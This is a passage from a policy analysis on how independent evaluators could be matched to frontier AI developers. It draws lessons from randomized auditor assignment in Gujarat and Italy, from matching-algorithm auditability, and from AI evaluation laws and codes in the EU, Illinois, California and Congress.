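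A contract could not cover everything an evaluator finds it needs, or every event, such as a security breach that forces the company to suspend outside logins. But it could specify who decides in such cases, how quickly, and what happens if no decision comes. For example, the evaluator could get extra days.

Even an incomplete contract can make ranking easier. In the earlier example, X was worth 10 to an evaluator with the promised access and 4 without it, while Y was worth 7 for certain. If enforceable terms guaranteed access worth at least 8 at X, the evaluator could rank X first without judging how far to trust X. If the guarantee were worth only 6, the evaluator would still have to judge whether it would get the promised access, but it would lose less if it didn't.

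### Who could hold a developer to them

The Army had two advantages that an AI clearinghouse would lack. First, it wrote the branches' choice rules itself. The branches had some influence. When they opposed giving more weight to volunteers they had put in the bottom tier, the Army dropped the idea. But no branch could decide on its own to take one cadet in place of two.

The Army could also enforce the contracts. A cadet who leaves early usually has to repay the cost of her education, which was $236,052 for the class of 2018. Cadets, who are the proposers, owe the extra years to the Army, which runs the match. In an AI match the developers would owe the access, so the clearinghouse would need the power to make the richest companies in the market provide it.

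A penalty of that size would not trouble a frontier developer. Extra days for the evaluator would be more useful, as long as the developer granted them. The clearinghouse could also publish a ruling that the developer had broken its contract, or bar the developer from describing the model as independently evaluated. To rule fairly, it would need someone who could inspect the developer's systems to see what the evaluator had been able to open. Government evaluators might be suitable, since some already handle confidential models, but they would need to stay out of matches whose terms they enforced.

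Restricting the developers' choice rules would be easier than enforcing access, because a form can impose most of the restrictions. But it would not necessarily get E2 a place. Suppose X declares on the form that it has one place and ranks the evaluators E3, E1, E2. With honest rankings, E3 goes to X, E1 goes to Y and E2 gets nothing, just as before. The only difference is that E2 can no longer do better by lying. To get E2 a place, someone would have to make X offer two places, which would take legal authority or a customer important enough to insist.

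## Gujarat's pollution auditors: assignment without choice

A regulator strong enough to make X offer a second place could also stop asking X which evaluators it wants. The Indian state of Gujarat tried something similar with industrial plants, which normally hire their own pollution auditors. For two years, a lottery chose the auditors for about half the plants in an experiment, and a central fund paid them. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a pollution reading met the legal limit. But the experiment changed several things at once, and a pollution auditor needs much less from a plant than an AI evaluator needs from a developer.

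### The experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to file an audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

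Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The 240 plants in the control group went on hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
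- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings.

Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some control plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particulate readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

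At plants with assigned auditors, the figure was about 5%. Some false reporting evidently continued at these plants, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

The difference isn't due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups. Over the whole experiment, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant assigned to it by lottery than at a plant that had hired it.

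About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less than control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This difference is partly due to a few very dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, and most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten. No regulator has a comparable record of punishing AI developers, so an honest evaluation might change their behavior less.

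### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show what random assignment achieved alone, because every plant in the treatment group got all the reforms at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that each reform depended on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with rechecks. Without rechecks, an auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. If the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still have reason to invent readings.

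The accuracy bonus started a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the treatment group then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison, since something else might have changed at the same time.

The lottery and the central fund would be easier to copy for AI evaluation than the rechecks. A second team can sample the same chimney ten days later, but to repeat an AI evaluation it would need the same version of the model and the same internal records, so the developer would have to cooperate twice. An accuracy bonus also requires something to compare the report with, which is difficult to obtain without settled methods of measurement.

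The 80% reduction is not a forecast for AI either, because many of Gujarat's auditors were making up numbers and there is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators.

### Random auditors in Italian towns

In 2011 Italy passed a reform that fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors, though Duflo and colleagues still knew of no such reform in 2013. It applied to the professional auditors who review town budgets. Mayors used to choose these auditors, but the law replaced their choice with a random draw as each sitting auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that had switched with towns that had not yet switched.

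| Share of auditors who | Mayor chose | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Lived in the town they audited | 31% | Under 1% |
| Stayed for a second term | 57% | 1% |
| Had the same surname as a local politician | 7% | 1% |

The towns' budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, without cuts to spending. Revenue from the local property tax rose by more than 20%, mainly because towns taxed property they had previously missed.

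This study comes closer than Gujarat's to isolating the effect of who appoints the auditor, though the reform also set experience requirements for larger towns. Some of the improvement came from the nearly 14,000 auditors who joined the list. In small towns, most of the gains followed the arrival of a new auditor. But finances also improved in towns with more than 5,000 residents, which could draw only established auditors.

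The reform also had a larger effect in towns where the last auditor the mayor chose was in a first term and could still hope for a second. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive, and it is relevant to the worry about AI evaluators and future access.

In December 2019, large municipalities won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees. AI developers would probably lobby against random assignment too.

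### The case for taking the choice away from developers

Supporters of a similar change in AI often cite credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge the safety of their securities. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors trusted the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed.

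Most official accounts also mention this conflict of interest, with varying confidence. Kane (2020), an official at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited a Senate report that attributed the agencies' errors to conflicts of interest. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* says only that shopping for ratings may have played a role, and lists other possible causes, such as the small number of agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct test, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one that charged the companies it rated and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

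Congress told the SEC to study whether a third party should assign credit rating agencies. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's December 2012 report compared an assignment system with two alternatives and recommended a roundtable as the next step. Credit ratings therefore illustrate the problem well but provide no evidence that assignment would solve it.

Even AI evaluators that take no fees from developers may depend on them for resources. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face used credits that OpenAI paid for, and the article's headline puts the cost at $400,000. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter proposes banning payments that depend on an evaluator's findings, but it would let companies choose their evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*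 (2026) objects to relying on vendors that companies select and proposes a central body for accreditation and funding.

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan. AI companies would pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would run the fund and assign evaluators, overseen by a committee with fixed terms. Evaluators would bid for each job with a plan stating the question, their methods and the evidence they needed. The administrator would reject bids that fell short on expertise or security, and only then compare costs. If several evaluators qualified, it would choose between them by a published rotation or a competition. The company could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. The fund would pay for completed stages of work, whatever the evaluator found.

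*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, proposes a different solution to the same problem. It notes that under most current plans for licensed evaluators, the developer would still select and pay the firm that certifies it. The essay would instead make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has reason to want an accurate evaluation. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for licensed evaluators, criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors, who would not even need a government licence.

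Brundage and colleagues list insurers, regulator-run pools and industry levies as possible funding sources, but recommend none because there is so little evidence about which works. Gujarat's experiment provides some evidence, but it tested one package of reforms in one industry.

### Four ways to assign an evaluator

A central fund could pay evaluators under any method of assignment, including deferred acceptance. The main methods compare as follows:

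| Method | Fit of expertise | Room for the developer's preferences | Exposure to manipulation | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Poor, unless only qualified teams enter | None, apart from objections | Low, if the entry rules are strict | Easy, if the draw is public |
| Rotation | Depends on whose turn it is | None officially, but timing can matter | Fairly high, because everyone knows who is next | Very easy |
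| Committee | Probably the best | Through lobbying and objections | Depends on the committee | Hard, because nobody can rerun a judgement |
| Deferred acceptance | Good, if the rankings reflect expertise | Extensive | Low for single evaluator teams, higher for developers | Hard without everyone's rankings |

Matching evaluators' expertise to the task matters more in AI evaluation than it did in Gujarat, where every auditor measured the same pollutants. A lottery might send a biology team to investigate deception. Even for audits of town budgets, Vannutelli found that random assignment helped more when the auditor had more expertise. A clearinghouse could restrict each draw to qualified teams, but for some risks there might be only two or three, and the developer could try to befriend all of them. Under a lottery, evaluators don't depend on the developer for another invitation, but they may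 still hope it will hire them. Bak-Coleman notes that the forum's employment check misses pending job offers.

A developer may have legitimate reasons to reject a team, such as poor security or business ties to a rival. A right to object can address these if the developer has to give evidence. Unlimited objections would let the developer choose its evaluator again, since a developer with three eligible teams could reject two to get the third.

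Rotation is easy to run, but AI companies can often influence which evaluator they get by changing when a model is finished. Suppose the next evaluator in line is E2, which is strict, followed by E3, which is lenient. X can delay its model until Y has taken E2, and then get E3. Gujarat's old three-year limit was also a form of rotation. Its weakness was even simpler, since the plant chose the next auditor itself.

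A committee can consider whether a team suits a particular model, but in Kalkar and colleagues' version evaluators would have to bid. Writing a detailed plan takes time, so a small team would have to guess which jobs it could win. Deferred acceptance avoids this guesswork once evaluators know how much they value each place. A lottery that decides only the order in which evaluators choose could avoid it too. Choosing honestly would then be obviously safe, but a poorly suited team with an early turn could take the place that most needed a specialist.

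### Checking that the rule was followed

Suppose a clearinghouse promises to let evaluators propose but secretly runs the algorithm with developers proposing. In the original three-by-three example, E1 would get Y instead of X, E2 would get X instead of Y, and neither evaluator would easily find out.

In *A Theory of Auditability for Allocation Mechanisms*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) ask how many participants must compare information to detect any departure from the promised rule. In their model, each participant knows its own ranking, priority score at each place and result. Under deferred acceptance, some departures can go undetected unless all participants compare information.

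To apply this to the example, suppose the developers' rankings come from scores. X gives E2 90 points, E1 70 and E3 50, while Y gives E1 90, E2 70 and E3 50. Any two evaluators who compare notes will find an innocent explanation for the result:

- **E1 and E2** would have got these places if E3 had scored 80 at X. E3 would have displaced E1, who would have displaced E2 at Y. E2 would then have displaced E3.
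- **E1 and E3** would have got theirs if E2 had ranked X first.
- **E2 and E3** would have got theirs if E1 had ranked Y first.

Only all three together can rule out every such explanation and prove that the clearinghouse broke its promise. Even all three can't prove it if developers submit private rankings instead of using scores that evaluators know, because X might have truncated its list to E2 alone, which would have produced the same matching.

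Two evaluators are enough to expose many other departures. For instance, if the clearinghouse gave X to E3 and Z to E1, E1 and E3 could compare scores and see that E1 should have had priority at X. No stable matching would have left E1 in that position. Departures are harder to expose when the clearinghouse picks the wrong stable matching, perhaps to please developers.

*Auditability in School Choice* (Grigoryan and Möller, 2024) shows that if evaluators instead choose in a fixed order, a rule called serial dictatorship, two of them are always enough to prove an error. The place that should have gone to the first wrongly placed evaluator was still available at its turn, so somebody later in the order must have it. Those two can compare their positions and prove the error. Immediate acceptance, which fills places permanently in each round, is just as easy to check, but it makes honest ranking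 risky.

These results are about participants checking the rule without outside help. In a market with a few dozen evaluator teams, an independent auditor could collect every ranking and rerun deferred acceptance in seconds, but would have to keep the rankings secret. A lottery needs outside scrutiny too. If an official draws the names in private, any result could have come from an honest draw, so evaluators could not tell whether the draw was honest by comparing information.

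### Priorities set by a public body

Deferred acceptance could also use a regulator's rankings instead of the developers' own, so developers would have no rankings to misstate. The regulator could score each team for each model, perhaps on expertise, security and the quality of past reports. An evaluator with one team could still rank places honestly without losing out, as long as its scores didn't depend on its ranking.

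Suppose one model's main risk is biological and another's is deception. A biology team and a deception team both prefer the first model because it is more famous. If the teams take turns choosing and the deception team goes first, each ends up with the wrong model. If the public body instead gives the better-suited team the higher score for each model, the biology team keeps the first model and the deception team moves to the second.

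However, scores matter only when teams want the same place. If the biology team preferred the second model and the deception team preferred the first, both would get their first choices, whatever their scores. The public body would therefore also need to set minimum qualifications, so that teams would be ineligible for models they weren't equipped to assess.

This design involves a compromise between fit and ease of checking. If the body ranked all teams in the same order for every model, there would be only one stable matching. Deferred acceptance would give the same result as letting the teams choose in that order, and two evaluators could expose any departure. Separate scores for each model allow for specialists, but they can bring back cases that are harder to check. Publishing the scores would help. In the three-by-three example, E1 and E2 would know that E3 scored only 50 at X and couldn't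 have displaced E1, so together they could prove that the clearinghouse had broken its promise.

Developers would still try to influence the criteria. A score for "working well with companies", for instance, could reward leniency. Developers could also still discourage strict teams from applying, as X did with S in an earlier example.

Receivers may also ignore the priorities, as some schools in Chicago did. Grigoryan and Möller cite an official audit of admissions for 2016–17, in which nearly 6,900 of about 18,200 admissions failed. Some failures may have been paperwork errors, and many principals didn't know all the rules. Others knew the rules and broke them, for example to favour the children of school employees. In such a small market, a developer would find it harder to admit the wrong evaluator unnoticed, but it could admit the right one and then give it very little access.

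### Access after the draw

Random assignment can send E1 to X, but X still decides which models and records E1 can open. X may be less helpful to E1 than to a team it chose.

Gujarat's auditors needed only samples from a pipe or chimney, but the plants still had some control over what the auditors found. Plants knew the dates of the visits in advance, so they could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Assigning auditors also didn't make more plants take part. About 30% of the treatment group filed no audit in each year, much like the control group, although the regulator could close a plant for failing to file. Some of the plants that didn't file had shut down or said that the rule didn't apply to them.

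Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate procedure for access. The evaluator's plan would list the evidence it needed, and an oversight body would decide whether the request was proportionate. A company that refused would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. An evaluator that still lacked the evidence could report that it was unable to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a pass by withholding records.

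An evaluator could adopt that last rule without waiting for an arbitrator, if it were allowed to publish its findings. But a finding of "insufficient evidence" would matter to X only if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer restricted X because of it. The other steps depend on institutions that mostly don't exist yet, and the arbitrator would need legal power over the developer.

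## AI evaluation laws and codes: who chooses and who sets access

Some laws already give outsiders a right to see inside AI companies. None uses a central match, and almost all let the company choose the outsider. The one clear exception is the European Commission's power to investigate a model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce what it calls systemic risks, but it doesn't require an outside evaluator. The commitment to use one comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the Act, or they can show it by other means.

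A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model, in addition to its own tests. The company is exempt from the independent tests if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The code's example of a search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and justify the missing evaluation to the EU's AI Office.

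The company chooses the evaluator and must provide adequate access, information and time. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough for most risks and methods, which is longer than many outside testers have had.

The exception for failed searches could reward a developer for making its place unattractive. Suppose X advertises a place with little access and strict limits on publication, and every serious evaluator goes to Y instead. X can then report that it found nobody. To catch this, the AI Office would have to examine what X offered as well as how long the call was open. A clearinghouse would have better evidence, because it could see how many evaluators had left X off their lists.

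The Commission can also evaluate a model under Article 92 of the Act, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can do so when a developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and it sets the deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose such fines from August 2026.

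### Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's safety and transparency rules.

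The developer selects and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's results. But the developer may hire the same auditor every year, or drop one it considers too critical, so the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer.

This audit also differs from a model evaluation because the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act. The Act mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on new models, and an auditor could check much of this from documents. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and a summary for each new model must state how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act does not appear to rule out a summary that reports no involvement.

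The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist for this work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI-specific risk management standards were written for narrower systems, before frontier models appeared.

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. An auditor without notes would find it hard to prove later that a record was missing. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify what it removes. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted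 copy.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The list of punishable failures includes not having an audit, but doesn't separately mention refusing the auditor access. The state's attorney general could argue that an audit without the necessary materials isn't the audit the Act requires. The auditor could not make that argument in court itself, because only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

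### California and Connecticut

California's SB 813 creates a state designation for AI evaluators but does not require developers to use designated organisations. The bill became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). An organisation can earn the designation by demonstrating expertise, independence and documented methods. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary and says it takes effect in January. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

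Connecticut's HB 5222, which passed in May 2026, gives companies more reason to take part. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pilot in which the state can approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems against its risk standards. Participation is voluntary, but a company that obtains verification can use it as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This makes verification more valuable to companies, which also makes a lenient verifier more valuable to them.

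Other states are further behind. Ohio has a bill for a voluntary licence, and Virginia has asked a commission to study whether such organisations would be useful.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

The bipartisan *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give evaluators much stronger rights, but Congress hasn't passed it. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to committee the same day (LegiScan, 2026). In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed it as only introduced.

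The bill would require large developers to have an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously, including models they use only internally.

The developer would still choose the verifier, but it would have less control over what happened next:

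- **Access.** The verifier could ask for any unredacted materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for its work. The developer's security rules would have to be narrowly tailored.
- **Timing.** The verifier would decide how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.
- **Reporting.** The report would go to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and would describe any material limits on access. The developer would publish a redacted version, but federal officials could have an overbroad redaction reviewed.
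- **Penalties.** Refusing access could cost up to $1 million for each day that the violation continued.

The bill also includes some protection against leniency. The department could order another assessment to check a verifier's findings, as engineering colleges checked pollution readings in Gujarat. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified had inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

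*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill would stop states from passing new laws on third-party auditing of frontier developers. If the bill passed, a state would probably need Congress to change the law before it could assign auditors through a central match.

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, each company should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work. An independent committee of the company's board would receive the findings. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's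 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

| Instrument | Status | Outside evaluator | Who selects it | Who sets access | If the developer refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Applies to signatories | Required, with exceptions | Developer | Developer, but it must be adequate | Possible breach of the AI Act |
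| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Law | When the Commission investigates | Commission | Commission | Fine of up to 3% of turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Annual compliance audit | Developer | Developer, within a duty to provide necessary materials | Up to $1 million at first, if this counts as having no audit |
| California SB 813 and Connecticut HB 5222 | Law | Voluntary | State approves candidates | No general duty to give access | No penalty for declining an evaluation |
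| FRONTIER Act | In committee | Continuous for the largest developers | Developer, from a licensed pool | Verifier asks, developer can add security rules | Up to $1 million a day |
| White House accord | Signed | Promised | No public selector | No enforceable terms | No legal penalty |

### What these rules would supply to a match

A match that evaluators could trust would need a fixed number of places, no private deals, sealed rankings and enforceable access terms. No existing law or code provides all four.

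Illinois comes closest to fixing the number of places, because it requires every covered developer to have at least one auditor a year. Under such a minimum, Y in the three-by-three example could not withdraw its only place. A law that allowed exactly one place per developer would also stop developers from gaining by hiding a place or filling one early, since that takes at least two places. But Illinois sets no maximum, and its requirement covers only compliance auditors, so a developer could still offer any number of places to teams that test its models.

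None of these laws and codes bans private deals between developers and evaluators. The Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act depend on such deals, since a developer meets its duty by signing a contract with an auditor of its choice. There are also no sealed rankings, because no one collects rankings.

The instruments differ most in how well they could enforce access. Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion refuses access for 30 days. The maximum fine would be $1.5 billion under the EU's investigative power and $30 million for one continuing violation under the FRONTIER Act. In Illinois it would be $1 million for a first violation, if refusing access counted as a violation.

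Such penalties could change how evaluators rank places. A large enough fine could lead an evaluator to trust X's promise of access and rank X first, even if X had broken promises before.

A clearinghouse would need a list of evaluators and a list of developers, and California and Illinois will each have one of the two. California will know which evaluators meet its standards, but it doesn't require developers to use them. Illinois will publish a list of large developers that have filed with the state, but it has no system for licensing auditors. The FRONTIER Act would create both lists.

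### What a law would have to add

The simplest way to create a binding match in Illinois would be to require each developer to hire the auditor that a clearinghouse assigned to it. Under the current wording, a developer that disliked its match could hire someone else and still comply. Britain's financial regulator already has a similar power. It can appoint an expert to review a firm and make the firm pay, though it can also let the firm appoint the expert.

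The law would then need a rule for developers that end up without a match. Suppose Y prefers E2 to E1 and X lists only E2. E2 stays at Y, E1 goes to Z, and X and E3 are unmatched. If X can then hire any qualified evaluator, it loses little by submitting a short list, and it may find a lenient team that never entered the match. If the clearinghouse instead assigns E3, X gets its last choice when an honest list would have matched it with E1, which discourages truncation. The EU code's exception for failed searches is closer to the first rule, since it lets the developer go ahead with no outside evaluator.

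A regulator would also have to set the number of places, perhaps one per developer for each major risk, before anyone submitted a ranking. To close the gaps described earlier, it would have to require every outside team with privileged access to go through the match, and it would have to replace developers' private rankings with public scores for evaluators.

Rules on access would need to be similarly detailed. A general duty to cooperate can fail even when the auditor is part of the government. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company for data about its automated system. The agency failed to give the state's auditor general complete and timely data, which impeded later audits.

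To prevent this, a law could require the standard terms and quick rulings already suggested. The EU's Digital Services Act offers a model for handling requests. Researchers who want data from online platforms must show that their request is necessary and proportionate, and a platform can propose an alternative. For AI evaluations, the law could also pause any time limits during a dispute.

Different laws could each create a match for the same developers. If Illinois, the federal government and the EU each assigned evaluators separately, an evaluator such as E1 might give up a place in one match to keep its team free for another. Evaluators could then no longer be sure that ranking developers honestly was their best strategy across all the matches. Illinois already lets a developer comply through a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, and a shared match could build on that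 arrangement.

Congress might also have to protect the match from antitrust claims, because competing companies would be using a common system to hire evaluators. It did this for the medical residency match in 2004, after doctors had sued.

### Security, trade secrets and capacity

Developers could object that a compulsory match would give people they don't trust access to their most sensitive systems. Stolen model weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, could be impossible to recover. Existing rules partly address this by letting developers require evaluators to work on the developers' premises. Kalkar and colleagues would also have a public or independent body check the security of evaluators and their staff before they became eligible.

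If X can raise a security concern after learning that it has been matched with E1, it can use the concern to get a different evaluator. Requiring X to raise the concern before the match, with evidence, would let a reviewer decide whether to remove E1 from X's list or from the whole pool. A new threat might still justify a late objection, but the clearinghouse could then choose the replacement.

The clearinghouse would be a target for spies because its records could reveal unreleased models. But it would need to hold little information. Evaluators could rank places identified by a code and a standard description, and developers could keep the technical details to themselves until the match was final.

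Trade secrets are a harder problem because the same evaluator might be matched with X one year and its rival Y the next, and the evaluator's staff can't forget what they learned at X. Confidentiality agreements and waiting periods would help, but long waiting periods would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how much protection is right. Too little would deter companies from giving access, and too much would let them withhold evidence or suppress findings.

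One solution is to let an evaluator see more than it can publish. E1 could examine X's training records on site and give its full findings to the regulator, while the public version left out the details that would help Y. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. Industry critics nevertheless objected to an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

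The remaining objection is that there are too few evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so five developers would release about 30 models a year. Testing each one for the EU code's four specified risks, at 20 business days per risk, would take 2,400 team-days, or about 11 teams working all year. The field has a few dozen teams, but this estimate leaves out the time needed to develop tests, write reports and examine internal use, and a biology team can't test for cyber security risks.

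A law could reduce the load by exempting minor updates, as the EU code does for models that are similarly safe. It could also start with one place per developer and add more as the field grew. The FRONTIER Act would delay its main assessment duty until a year after the first licensed verifier had capacity for a client, and would require an annual report on whether supply was meeting demand.

A shortage of evaluators would make a match more useful to the existing ones, because they would do most of the choosing and could favour developers with better access terms. The match couldn't create more evaluators, though, and if it were compulsory, the developers they passed over would still need one. The regulator would have to decide whether to delay those developers' models, accept a less qualified team or let the models go ahead without an outside evaluation.
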